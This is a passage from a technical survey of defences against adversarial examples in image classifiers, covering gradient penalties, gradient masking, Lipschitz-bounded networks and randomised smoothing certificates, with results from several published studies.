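The penalty made the networks substantially more robust, but the network trained adversarially at 2/255 was more accurate than either penalised network on clean images and at both attack sizes. The penalty's advantage was that training took less time.

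The average ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.12 for the ordinary network, 0.81 for the most heavily penalised network and 0.74 for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. However, that last network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and the most heavily penalised network had a clean accuracy of only 79.7%.

The gains on ImageNet were smaller. Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. With λ = 1, clean top-5 accuracy fell from 93.1% to 89.7%, while robust top-5 accuracy rose from 9.8% to 47.2% at 2/255 and from 1.1% to 4.1% at 8/255. They did not adversarially train an ImageNet network for comparison because it would have taken too long.

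### The ImageNet result with a transformer

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came much closer to adversarial training on ImageNet. They used the base size of the Swin transformer, an image network that relates patches of an image to one another. They started from a network that had already learned ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, or passes through the training set, while minimising

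0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/s)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient's components. The attack size ε is 4/255, and s = 0.225 converts it to the scale of the network's normalised inputs. The penalty approximates the damage from a worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation, but the network trains only on unperturbed images.

The adversarially trained comparison model started from the same network and used a leading published training recipe, with three PGD steps per batch. The table gives clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation sizes, and time per training batch.

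| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalised network achieved 92% of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at 4/255, with slightly higher clean accuracy and 63% of the computing time per batch. Training with the penalty takes less time because it needs five passes through the network per batch, compared with eight for adversarial training, where each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass. Ordinary training needs two passes per batch.

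The gap in robust accuracy was 0.4 points at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 1.2 points at 2/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that these gaps might have been wider if the adversarially trained network had been trained on attacks smaller than 4/255. They also ran 100-step PGD at sizes up to 32/255, eight times the size used in the penalty, and the gap stayed below 10 points.

A penalty on the loss gradient could defeat attacks merely by masking gradients, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks and adding attacks with other loss functions each changed the result by less than 0.1 points. The penalised network correctly classified 63.6% of images perturbed to fool the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% under a direct 100-step PGD attack. If the penalised network's gradients had been misleading,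 the transferred perturbations might have worked better than the direct ones.

Training with the penalty was also more stable than training on single-step FGSM examples. The FGSM-trained network collapsed after about 43 epochs. By epoch 57, it still had 52% accuracy against FGSM but only 9.8% against 100-step PGD. The penalised network did not collapse in 100 epochs, and its accuracy against 10-step PGD was already 0.8 points higher just before the FGSM-trained network collapsed.

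Applying the penalty to adversarial images instead of clean ones gave a small further gain. After one extra epoch of this training, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 56.5% and a clean accuracy of 76.6%. This combination loses the saving in computing time, because it still requires generating adversarial images.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried controlling the gradient's direction without penalising its size. In robust networks, the gradient tends to be largest along object edges, while in ordinary networks it tends to be largest in flat areas. They therefore trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with a map of the image's edges. The network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. This method is much less effective than penalising the gradient's size, but it shows that direction matters too.

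### Why the activation function matters

Earlier researchers had used similar penalties on ImageNet with far less success. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Many convolutional networks use ReLU, which returns the larger of its input and zero, so its graph has a corner at zero. Swin transformers use GeLU, which has a similar shape but is smooth.

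To isolate this effect, they took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLU units with GeLU or SiLU, which are both smooth functions. The replacement lowered clean accuracy to zero, so they retrained all three versions for three epochs before applying either the penalty or adversarial training for 50 epochs. They again measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation function | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: robust |
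|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GeLU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only one point with adversarial training. The penalised ReLU network also lost most of its clean accuracy, and it was less robust than a simple trade-off between accuracy and robustness would predict, which suggests that the optimisation failed.

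The penalty is hard to optimise in a ReLU network because the slope changes in jumps. A ReLU unit has a slope of 1 when its input is positive and 0 when its input is negative, so each class score is a piecewise linear function of the image whose slope changes only when a unit switches on or off. Training has to reduce this slope through small changes to the weights, but the derivative of the penalty gives no information about when a unit will switch.

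A single ReLU unit receives x + c, where x = 0.5 is the input and c is a trainable offset. If c = −0.49, the unit's input is 0.01, its slope is 1 and the penalty J²/2 is 0.5. If c = −0.51, the unit's input is −0.01, so its slope and the penalty are both zero. Lowering c by 0.02 would remove the penalty, but gradient descent on the penalty would not change c, because the penalty's derivative with respect to c is zero at both values.

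With SiLU, the same change in c lowers the slope from 0.505 to 0.495 and the penalty from 0.1275 to 0.1225. The penalty's derivative with respect to c is about 0.25 throughout, so gradient descent moves c in the direction that reduces the penalty. In a large ReLU network, one update can switch many units at once and change the slope in ways that the derivative does not reflect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that the gradient of a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce its size.

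The experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues shows that the ReLU version of the ResNet-50 performed poorly under a penalty strong enough to bring the smooth versions close to adversarial training, but not that slope penalties always fail with ReLU. Finlay and Oberman's penalised CIFAR-10 networks used ReLU, as did the networks of Jakubovitz and Giryes. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also used the same penalty weight for all three versions, and a lighter penalty might have left the ReLU version with better accuracy.

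The size of the gradient changes drastically at the start of training, and even smooth networks failed when the initial learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step size for each weight. This may be another reason earlier work got poor results.

### Penalising the most influential input component

More recently, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalised the Jacobian's two-to-infinity norm, which is the length of its longest row. Their Jacobian has one row for each input component, so this norm measures the most influential component's combined effect on all class scores. For J = diag(3, 1), its square is 9, while the squared Frobenius norm is 10. The difference can be much greater for an image, where the Frobenius norm adds up the effects of thousands of components.

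The experiments used a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, trained on CIFAR-100 and on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table shows accuracy under PGD attacks of size 2/255, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 20.2% |
| Frobenius norm | 13.3% | 20.7% |
| Two-to-infinity norm | 14.5% | 23.4% |

The new penalty did better than the Frobenius penalty on both datasets, and Tsyganov and colleagues report that it also improved accuracy on clean images. But the gain in robustness is small. PGD reduced the best CIFAR-100 network to 14.5% accuracy with only two steps and an attack size of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size for CIFAR. A longer attack or AutoAttack would probably lower accuracy further for all of the networks. On CIFAR-100, the Frobenius penalty raised accuracy under PGD but lowered it under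 FGSM, from 24.4% to 23.5%, so the direction of a small effect can depend on the attack.

The experiment is therefore better evidence about which norm to penalise than about how robust a penalised network can become. The two-to-infinity norm also took more computation to estimate, with five multiplications by the Jacobian compared with one for the Frobenius norm. However, four of the five can run in parallel, and Tsyganov and colleagues found that applying the penalty at only one training step in 50 still improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to one point, with almost no extra training time.

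A network may also become smoother without a penalty. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) found in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that training with a large learning rate can have this effect. However, they measured the stability of explanations for the network's predictions, not the stability of the predictions themselves.

### The cost in clean accuracy

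Jakubovitz and Giryes concluded that a Jacobian penalty barely affects clean accuracy, as did Hoffman and colleagues, but their measurements support this only for moderate values of the penalty weight λ. Jakubovitz and Giryes varied λ on CIFAR-10 and measured the average DeepFool perturbation as a fraction of the image's norm.

| λ | Clean accuracy | Average DeepFool perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.8% | 1.21% |
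| 0.1 | 89.2% | 2.69% |
| 0.5 | 89.2% | 3.42% |
| 1 | 87.8% | 4.08% |
| 2 | 86.3% | 4.83% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 4.60% |

Raising λ to 0.5 made the perturbation nearly three times longer without reducing accuracy. Beyond that, each gain in robustness came with some loss of clean accuracy, and at λ = 5 both measures were worse than at λ = 2. A likely reason is that a very heavy penalty shrinks the margins along with the slopes. The pattern was the same on MNIST, where robustness peaked at λ = 0.1 and clean accuracy fell to 95.2% at λ = 1.

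Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found a similar trade-off on ImageNet. They lowered the weight on the loss as they raised the weight on the penalty. Increasing the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 51.6% to 52.5%, the highest value in their sweep, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.8% to about 76.2%. Over this range, clean accuracy fell by nearly two percentage points for each point gained in robust accuracy.

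MNIST is a poor guide to how much clean accuracy a Jacobian penalty sacrifices, because its classes are so far apart. Even without a penalty, the average DeepFool perturbation was 20.7% of the image's length on MNIST, compared with 1.2% on CIFAR-10. A network can therefore become much less sensitive on MNIST and still tell the digits apart. The early studies also chose λ partly to preserve clean accuracy, so we would expect their main results to show a small loss.

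On ImageNet, the penalised network classified 77.8% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network, so it made about 40% more mistakes. Adversarial training reduced accuracy slightly more, to 77.2%, but provided more robustness. Choosing a slope penalty over adversarial training therefore does little to avoid the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

Clean accuracy fell further in a CIFAR-10 experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, from 89.4% to 77.7% with the penalty and to 69.8% with adversarial training. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 39.6% with the penalty and 42.1% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is a weak benchmark, so the penalty's apparent advantage, about eight more points of clean accuracy for 2.5 points less robustness, may not hold against a stronger one. Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network,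 which had a different architecture, reached 83.7% clean accuracy, and the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the public ranking has far higher clean and robust accuracy.

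## Why a small Jacobian at the data points is not a guarantee

A Jacobian penalty measures a network's slope only at the training images. An attacker can move anywhere inside the ball of allowed perturbations, where the slope may be very different. A score with a single input x shows how misleading the slope at one point can be:

s(x) = 1 − 2·sigmoid((x − 0.1)/0.005)

Here sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)), which rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The classifier predicts one class when the score s is positive and the other when it is negative. At x = 0, the score is almost exactly 1 and its slope is about −8 × 10⁻⁷. A straight line from that point with the same slope would reach zero only at about x = 1.2 million, but the score changes sign at x = 0.1. Nearly all of the drop happens between 0.08 and 0.12, where the slope reaches −100.

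Penalising the slope at x = 0 has almost no effect on this function during training. Suppose the nearest training example of the other class is at x = 1. Moving the boundary from 0.1 to 0.5 would make the example at x = 0 five times more robust, but it could barely reduce the penalty, because the squared slope there is already only 7 × 10⁻¹³. The cross-entropy loss would also barely change, because the scores at the two examples are already close to their limits of 1 and −1.

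### Slope relative to margin

Even at a single point, the slope matters only relative to the margin. In the earlier two-class example, J = diag(3, 1) and the logits are 2 and 0. Dividing both logits by ten lowers ‖J‖² from 10 to 0.1, but it also lowers the margin from 2 to 0.2, so the first-order distance to the boundary stays at 0.63.

The cross-entropy loss discourages this rescaling, but a large enough λ outweighs it. In the example, rescaling raises the cross-entropy from 0.13 to 0.60 and lowers the penalty (λ/2)‖J‖² by 4.95λ. If λ is more than about 0.095, the rescaled network has a lower total loss, even though perturbations of the same size still change its predictions.

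Finlay and Oberman describe the same effect in defences that change the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A high temperature makes the slopes of the probabilities small but also pushes the probabilities towards 1/C, which closes the gap between them. A very low temperature keeps the gap wide, but the Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

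### Bounds that include curvature

Finlay and Oberman derive conditions under which a small gradient does imply robustness. They use a loss ℓ(x) equal to the highest wrong-class output minus the correct-class output, so ℓ is negative for a correctly classified image and zero at the boundary. For any perturbation v no longer than ε,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ‖∇ℓ(x)‖·‖v‖ + ω(ε)

where ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation, over all inputs and all perturbations of that size. If the curvature of the loss never exceeds C, then ω(ε) is at most Cε²/2. Two bounds follow for a correctly classified image:

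- If L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, no perturbation shorter than −ℓ(x)/L can change the prediction.
- If −ℓ(x) is at least ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε), no perturbation shorter than ε can change it.

The second bound requires a wide gap, a small gradient and a small ω. An exact input-gradient penalty directly reduces only the gradient. In the one-input example, the linear approximation around x = 0 is wrong by almost 1 at a distance of 0.1, which is enough to close the whole gap.

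Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, calculated how curvature shortens the distance to the boundary. Let g be the gradient of the loss, c the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, and ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss is exactly quadratic near x, the shortest adversarial perturbation has a length of at least

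(‖g‖/ν)·(√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = 1 and the same gradient at x in every case (‖g‖ = 1), this distance falls from 1 when there is no curvature to 0.73 when ν = 1, 0.36 when ν = 10 and 0.13 when ν = 100.

They then trained networks with a penalty on how much the loss gradient changes between an image and a nearby point. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 0% for an ordinary network and 43.7% for an adversarially trained one. Clean accuracy was 81.2% with the penalty and 79.4% with adversarial training.

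Curvature at a single point can mislead in the same way as slope. In the one-input example, the second derivative at x = 0 is about −0.00016, and a quadratic approximation puts the boundary at x = 110. ReLU networks are a more extreme case, because their logits have zero curvature everywhere except at the corners. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measure changes in the gradient over a finite distance.

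A certificate needs an upper bound on the slope or curvature throughout the region it covers. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) gives such a bound, using the size of the margin's Hessian throughout a ball around the input. In the one-input example, the magnitude of the slope never exceeds 100, which certifies a radius of 1/100 = 0.01 at x = 0. The second derivative never exceeds about 7,700, which certifies a radius of 0.016. Both certificates are valid but cover only a small part of the true distance of 0.1.

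Proving such bounds for a whole network is difficult. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, derived limits on the Hessian's eigenvalues that hold for every input, provided the activation functions are differentiable and have bounded second derivatives. They also used the limit as a training penalty. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 69.8% for a two-layer network, 57.8% for three layers and 53.2% for four. For 44% of images with two layers, the method found an adversarial example and proved that none was closer. This share fell to 20% with four layers. If the eigenvalue limits are much larger than the true values, the certificate becomes too small to be useful, which is a particular problem for deep networks trained without the penalty.

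Finlay and Oberman could not compute L or ω(ε) exactly, so they estimated both by sampling the largest values over batches of images and fitting a statistical distribution to predict how high the values might go. The resulting bounds are not certificates. On CIFAR-10, the estimated bound for their network with λ = 0.1 implied a robust accuracy of at least 80.6% at 2/255, but attacks lowered it to 75.1%. Finlay and Oberman call the bounds heuristic and acknowledge that some images violate them.

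### Gradient masking

A flat region around each training image could also make a network look more robust than it is. In the one-input example, an attack whose steps are proportional to the slope would barely move from x = 0. An attack that uses only the slope's sign, which is correct here, would still reach the boundary. But if the transition were ten times narrower, the slope at x = 0 would be about 10⁻⁸³, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the sign-based attack would fail too. With thousands of inputs, a tiny gradient can also point away from the nearest boundary.

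*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* distinguishes defences designed to make gradients unusable from networks that learn to mask them. A slope penalty could produce the learned kind if training made the network flat at the images and steep nearby. The paper lists five warning signs:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative attacks.
- Attacks without access to gradients succeed more often than attacks that use them.
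- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- Raising the perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) looked for similar signs in CIFAR-10 networks, including three ResNet-18s trained with a Jacobian penalty. The tests included SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs to estimate the direction in which to perturb the input. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attacks of size 8/255.

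| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.1 | 77.5% | 12.0% | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 0.5 | 71.0% | 15.0% | 9.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% |
| Jacobian penalty, λ = 1 | 63.5% | 18.5% | 13.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| PGD examples at 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| FGSM examples at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

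The network trained on FGSM examples shows clear masking, with 77% accuracy under a one-step attack and 0% under PGD. The three penalised networks do not show this pattern. PGD was more effective against them than FGSM or SPSA, and it reduced their accuracy to zero when the perturbation size was unlimited. Gomes had particularly suspected Jacobian penalties of causing masking, because they directly shrink gradients, but did not classify these networks as masked.

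Gomes also compared the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which should be similar if the gradient at the image is a good guide to the surrounding region. Their average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions) was 0.58 to 0.67 for the penalised networks, 0.72 for the network trained on PGD examples and 0.06 for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. Penalising the slope at the images therefore seems to have made these networks more regular nearby too, unlike in the one-input example.

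These results agree with those of Finlay and Oberman. PGD found the closest adversarial example for most of their images, which would be unlikely if the gradients were badly misleading. But for a significant minority of images, one of the other three attacks found a closer example, so PGD alone would have overstated robustness.

The two studies differ much more in how robust their networks were. Gomes's most heavily penalised network kept only 10% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while Finlay and Oberman's kept 41.3% under their four attacks. The penalties, architectures and attacks all differed, so we cannot attribute the gap to any one of them. Gomes's accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of only about 200 images. Neither study found that slope penalties inevitably mask gradients, but Gomes's results show that a network can have informative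 gradients and still be easy to fool.

### When adversarial training is a slope penalty

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to a Jacobian penalty. The penalty uses an operator norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a perturbation:

‖J‖_{p,q} = the maximum of ‖Jv‖_q over all v with ‖v‖_p = 1

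The subscript p gives the norm that measures the input perturbation, and q gives the norm that measures the change in the logits. When both are 2, this is the spectral norm. The equivalence holds for norms of 1, 2 or ∞ under three conditions:

- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks are, and the whole ε-ball lies inside one linear piece.
- The attack tries to maximise the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, measured in the ℓq norm.
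- The attack's step size tends to infinity, so each new direction depends only on the latest gradient.

Within one linear piece, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ, so the largest possible change is ε‖J‖_{p,q}. There, PGD finds the worst direction in the same way as the power method, which estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J and then by its transpose. For J = diag(3, 1), whose spectral norm is 3, starting from a vector with two equal components gives an estimate of 2.98 after one round and 2.9998 after two.

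The condition on the ε-ball limits how far the theorem applies to practical attacks, whose ε-balls usually contain many linear pieces. After its first step, PGD uses the Jacobian at the perturbed image, so adversarial training can respond to steep regions that a penalty at the original image would miss. In the one-input example, an attack with ε = 0.15 would cross the boundary at 0.1, and training on the resulting point would push the boundary further away.

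Roth and colleagues found that the equivalence holds approximately over larger distances. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with each method and matched their clean accuracy. The adversarially trained and spectrally penalised networks were equally robust to a ten-step attack. In both, the Jacobian at the image still predicted the outputs well across the whole training ball, even in directions chosen by an attack. The ordinary network was much less linear. These measurements on test images do not prove that the Jacobian stays nearly constant in every direction.

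The spectral penalty can also use the classifier's output at a point away from the image. Roth and colleagues found that penalising ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖², where v is the direction from the power method, was slightly more stable numerically than penalising the spectral norm directly. This version measures the change over the full distance ε, so it can detect a steep transition inside the ball if the step along v crosses it.

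They argue that an input-gradient penalty protects less well against iterative attacks, because a single gradient usually approximates the worst direction poorly. They also expect a Frobenius penalty to work less well, since it spreads its effect over every direction in which the Jacobian stretches the input. In a later ImageNet result by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, an input-gradient penalty came close to adversarial training, which suggests that the penalty's disadvantage can be fairly small in a smooth network.

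### Lipschitz-bounded networks

Slope control can provide a guarantee if it limits the slope everywhere. If a network's Lipschitz constant is at most L in the ℓ2 norm, a perturbation δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times as much, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. This gives the radius stated earlier, within which the prediction cannot change:

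margin / (√2·L)

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the certified radius is 0.35. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gave an early proof of this result and used it to train networks. The method added √2·L·ε to every wrong-class score during training, so the correct class's score had to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of ε.

A large margin gives a large radius only if L is small. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 has a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

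Limiting L does not by itself restrict where the boundary can go. In the one-input example, the score 0.1 − x gives the same predictions as s(x). Its slope is −1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz certificate at x = 0 is the full distance to the boundary, 0.1, which is ten times the certificate for s(x). But a penalty on the squared slope at x = 0 would be more than a trillion times larger for 0.1 − x than for s(x), so it would favour s(x), even though s(x) is harder to certify.

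The simplest upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant L is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. For a linear layer, this constant is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. Like layer-wise penalties, the product ignores that one layer can undo another's stretching. For example, diag(2, 0.5) followed by diag(0.5, 2) leaves every input unchanged, but the product of the spectral norms is 4. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their bound for an unregularised network was about 40 times the true Lipschitz constant. Replacing the global constant with the local one near each image would have improved the certificates by only another 13% or so, so most of the looseness came from combining the layers.

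Most current designs avoid this problem by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and so does any product of these matrices.

Adding (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, where I is the identity matrix, pushes a weight matrix W towards orthogonality. This is a soft penalty, so training usually brings W close to orthogonal without making it exactly so. If each of 32 layers had a spectral norm of 1.01, the product of these norms would be 1.37, and a certificate that assumed L = 1 could overstate the radius by 37%. Such a network can still have a valid certificate, but this requires calculating an upper bound on L from its final weights.

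A hard constraint prevents training from producing an unsuitable matrix. For example, the program can train an unrestricted matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ) as the layer's weights. This matrix exponential is orthogonal for every θ, and with two inputs it is always a rotation. Alternatively, the program can update W directly by multiplying it by a small rotation at each step, which keeps it orthogonal.

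*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the second approach to train networks with up to two billion parameters. It also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features by one position. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly reverse its sign.

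The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. Some networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Dataset and training images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
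| CIFAR-100, with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, original | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The networks trained with generated images also had twice as many parameters, so the extra data does not explain the whole improvement.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one network for a radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1. The first had a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2%, and the second had 41.0% and 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks in their comparison had certified accuracies of 40.7% and 14.2%. The improvement was larger at the radius of 1, but both new networks have a clean accuracy far below the 77.8% of the penalised Swin transformer, which has no certificate.

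Larger networks may narrow this gap. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the layers four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. More data also helps, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

The guarantee assumes that L is a true upper bound and that the program calculates it correctly. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the radius. In the example with J = diag(3, 1), one round gave 2.98 instead of 3. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in a published certification program. The program certified 98.4% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples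 within that radius for an even larger share of the images. They add that the low-precision arithmetic used to train LipNeXt makes its Lipschitz constant depend on rounding throughout the calculation.

Architecture is another limitation because the attention layers in transformers multiply one function of the input by another, so their slope can grow without bound as the input grows. Replacements with a bounded slope exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this limitation because its certificate does not depend on the base classifier's architecture.

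## How randomised smoothing yields a certified radius

Randomised smoothing averages the network's decisions over random noise, which limits how quickly the result can change with the input. The certified radius depends only on the noise level and on how often the network returns each class for noisy copies of the input, so computing it does not require measuring or restricting the network's slope.

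### The smoothed classifier

The base classifier f can be any function that assigns a class to an input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class c with the largest value of

P_c(x) = Pr[f(x + η) = c]

where η is a vector of independent normal random numbers, one for each input component, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. P_c(x) is the smoothed probability of class c, the share of votes it would receive from infinitely many noisy copies of x. It differs from a softmax probability because f casts a whole vote for its predicted class, however narrow the margin.

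The classifiers f and g can return different classes for the same input. Suppose f takes a single number as input and returns class B between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A everywhere else. At x = 0, f returns B, but noise with σ = 1 moves the input out of that interval 55% of the time, so g returns A.

The noise is usually much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For an ImageNet image with σ = 0.5, the noise vector is typically about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194 long, while certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial one. But the noise is spread over 150,528 dimensions, and its standard deviation along any one direction is only 0.5. An adversarial perturbation lies along a single direction, so the certified radius is comparable to σ, not 194.

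### How averaging limits the slope

Moving the input from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap almost completely, so f receives nearly the same inputs. When δ has length 0.1σ, the clouds share 96% of their probability, so no smoothed probability can change by more than four percentage points for any classifier f.

The same reasoning gives a limit on the slope. Let h be any function with values between 0 and 1, and let H(x) be the average of h(x + η) over the noise. If h is 1 wherever f returns class c and 0 elsewhere, then H is the smoothed probability P_c. This h jumps at every decision boundary, so its slope there is infinite. H can be written as an integral,

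H(x) = ∫ h(t) φ(t − x) dt

where φ is the probability density of the noise. Because x appears only in the density, differentiating H does not require differentiating h. The derivative of φ(t − x) with respect to x is φ(t − x)(t − x)/σ², so

∇H(x) = E[η h(x + η)] / σ²

This identity is known as Stein's lemma. The slope of H in the direction of a unit vector u is therefore the average of (u·η)h(x + η), divided by σ². The quantity u·η is a normal random number with standard deviation σ. The average is largest when h is 1 wherever u·η is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. It then equals σ/√(2π), the average of the positive part of u·η, which gives

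‖∇H(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ

Doubling the noise level halves this limit. Nothing in the derivation depends on how steep f is or how many components the input has.

Some papers state a limit twice as large. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) first proves a limit of √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.80/σ, by replacing u·η with its absolute value. That limit is right for a function ranging from −1 to 1, but a probability cannot be negative. *GREAT Score* (2023) repeats the larger value. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) gives the smaller one and attributes the improvement to an assumption that the base classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the derivation above does not need that assumption.

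With two classes, the prediction can change only if the winning class's smoothed probability falls from its original value, pA, to 1/2. Because the slope of this probability is limited, the perturbation must be at least (pA − 1/2)·σ√(2π) long. This certified radius is 1.00σ when pA = 0.9 and 1.23σ when pA = 0.99, and it cannot exceed about 1.25σ.

### The guarantee from differential privacy

The first guarantee for randomised smoothing came from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), which adapted a technique for protecting personal data. The technique adds noise to a computation on a database so that its output reveals little about any one record. The paper treats an image as the database and its pixels as the records. The noise then limits how much changing a few pixels can shift the distribution of outputs, and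 therefore how much it can affect the classifier's decision.

A random computation M is differentially private, with parameters β and γ, if for any two sufficiently similar inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^β · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + γ

Smaller β and γ mean the output depends less on the change in input. Any further computation on a private output is also private, so the network that processes the noisy image can have any architecture.

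Applying the inequality in both directions limits the damage from a perturbation. If the two leading classes have smoothed probabilities pA and pB, the leader keeps at least (pA − γ)/e^β and the other class gets at most e^β·pB + γ. The prediction cannot change if

pA > e^(2β)·pB + (1 + e^β)γ

For Gaussian noise, a standard result in differential privacy shows that β and γ are valid for perturbations up to length σβ/√(2 log(1.25/γ)), provided β is at most 1. For example, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.05 cover perturbations up to 0.197σ. If pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the leading class's probability stays at or above 52% and the other class's stays at or below 21%, so the prediction is certified at that distance. The best choice of β and γ extends the radius to 0.39σ.

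This guarantee is valid but loose. With pA = 0.9, the tight analysis below shows that a perturbation of length 0.197σ cannot lower the leading class's probability below 86%, while the privacy inequality guarantees only 52%.

Lecuyer and colleagues used their method, PixelDP, to produce the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Their design also allows noise to be added after one of the network's early layers, but the layers before the noise must then have a known limit on how much they can amplify an input change. Adding the noise directly to the image avoids this requirement.

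### A larger radius from Rényi divergence

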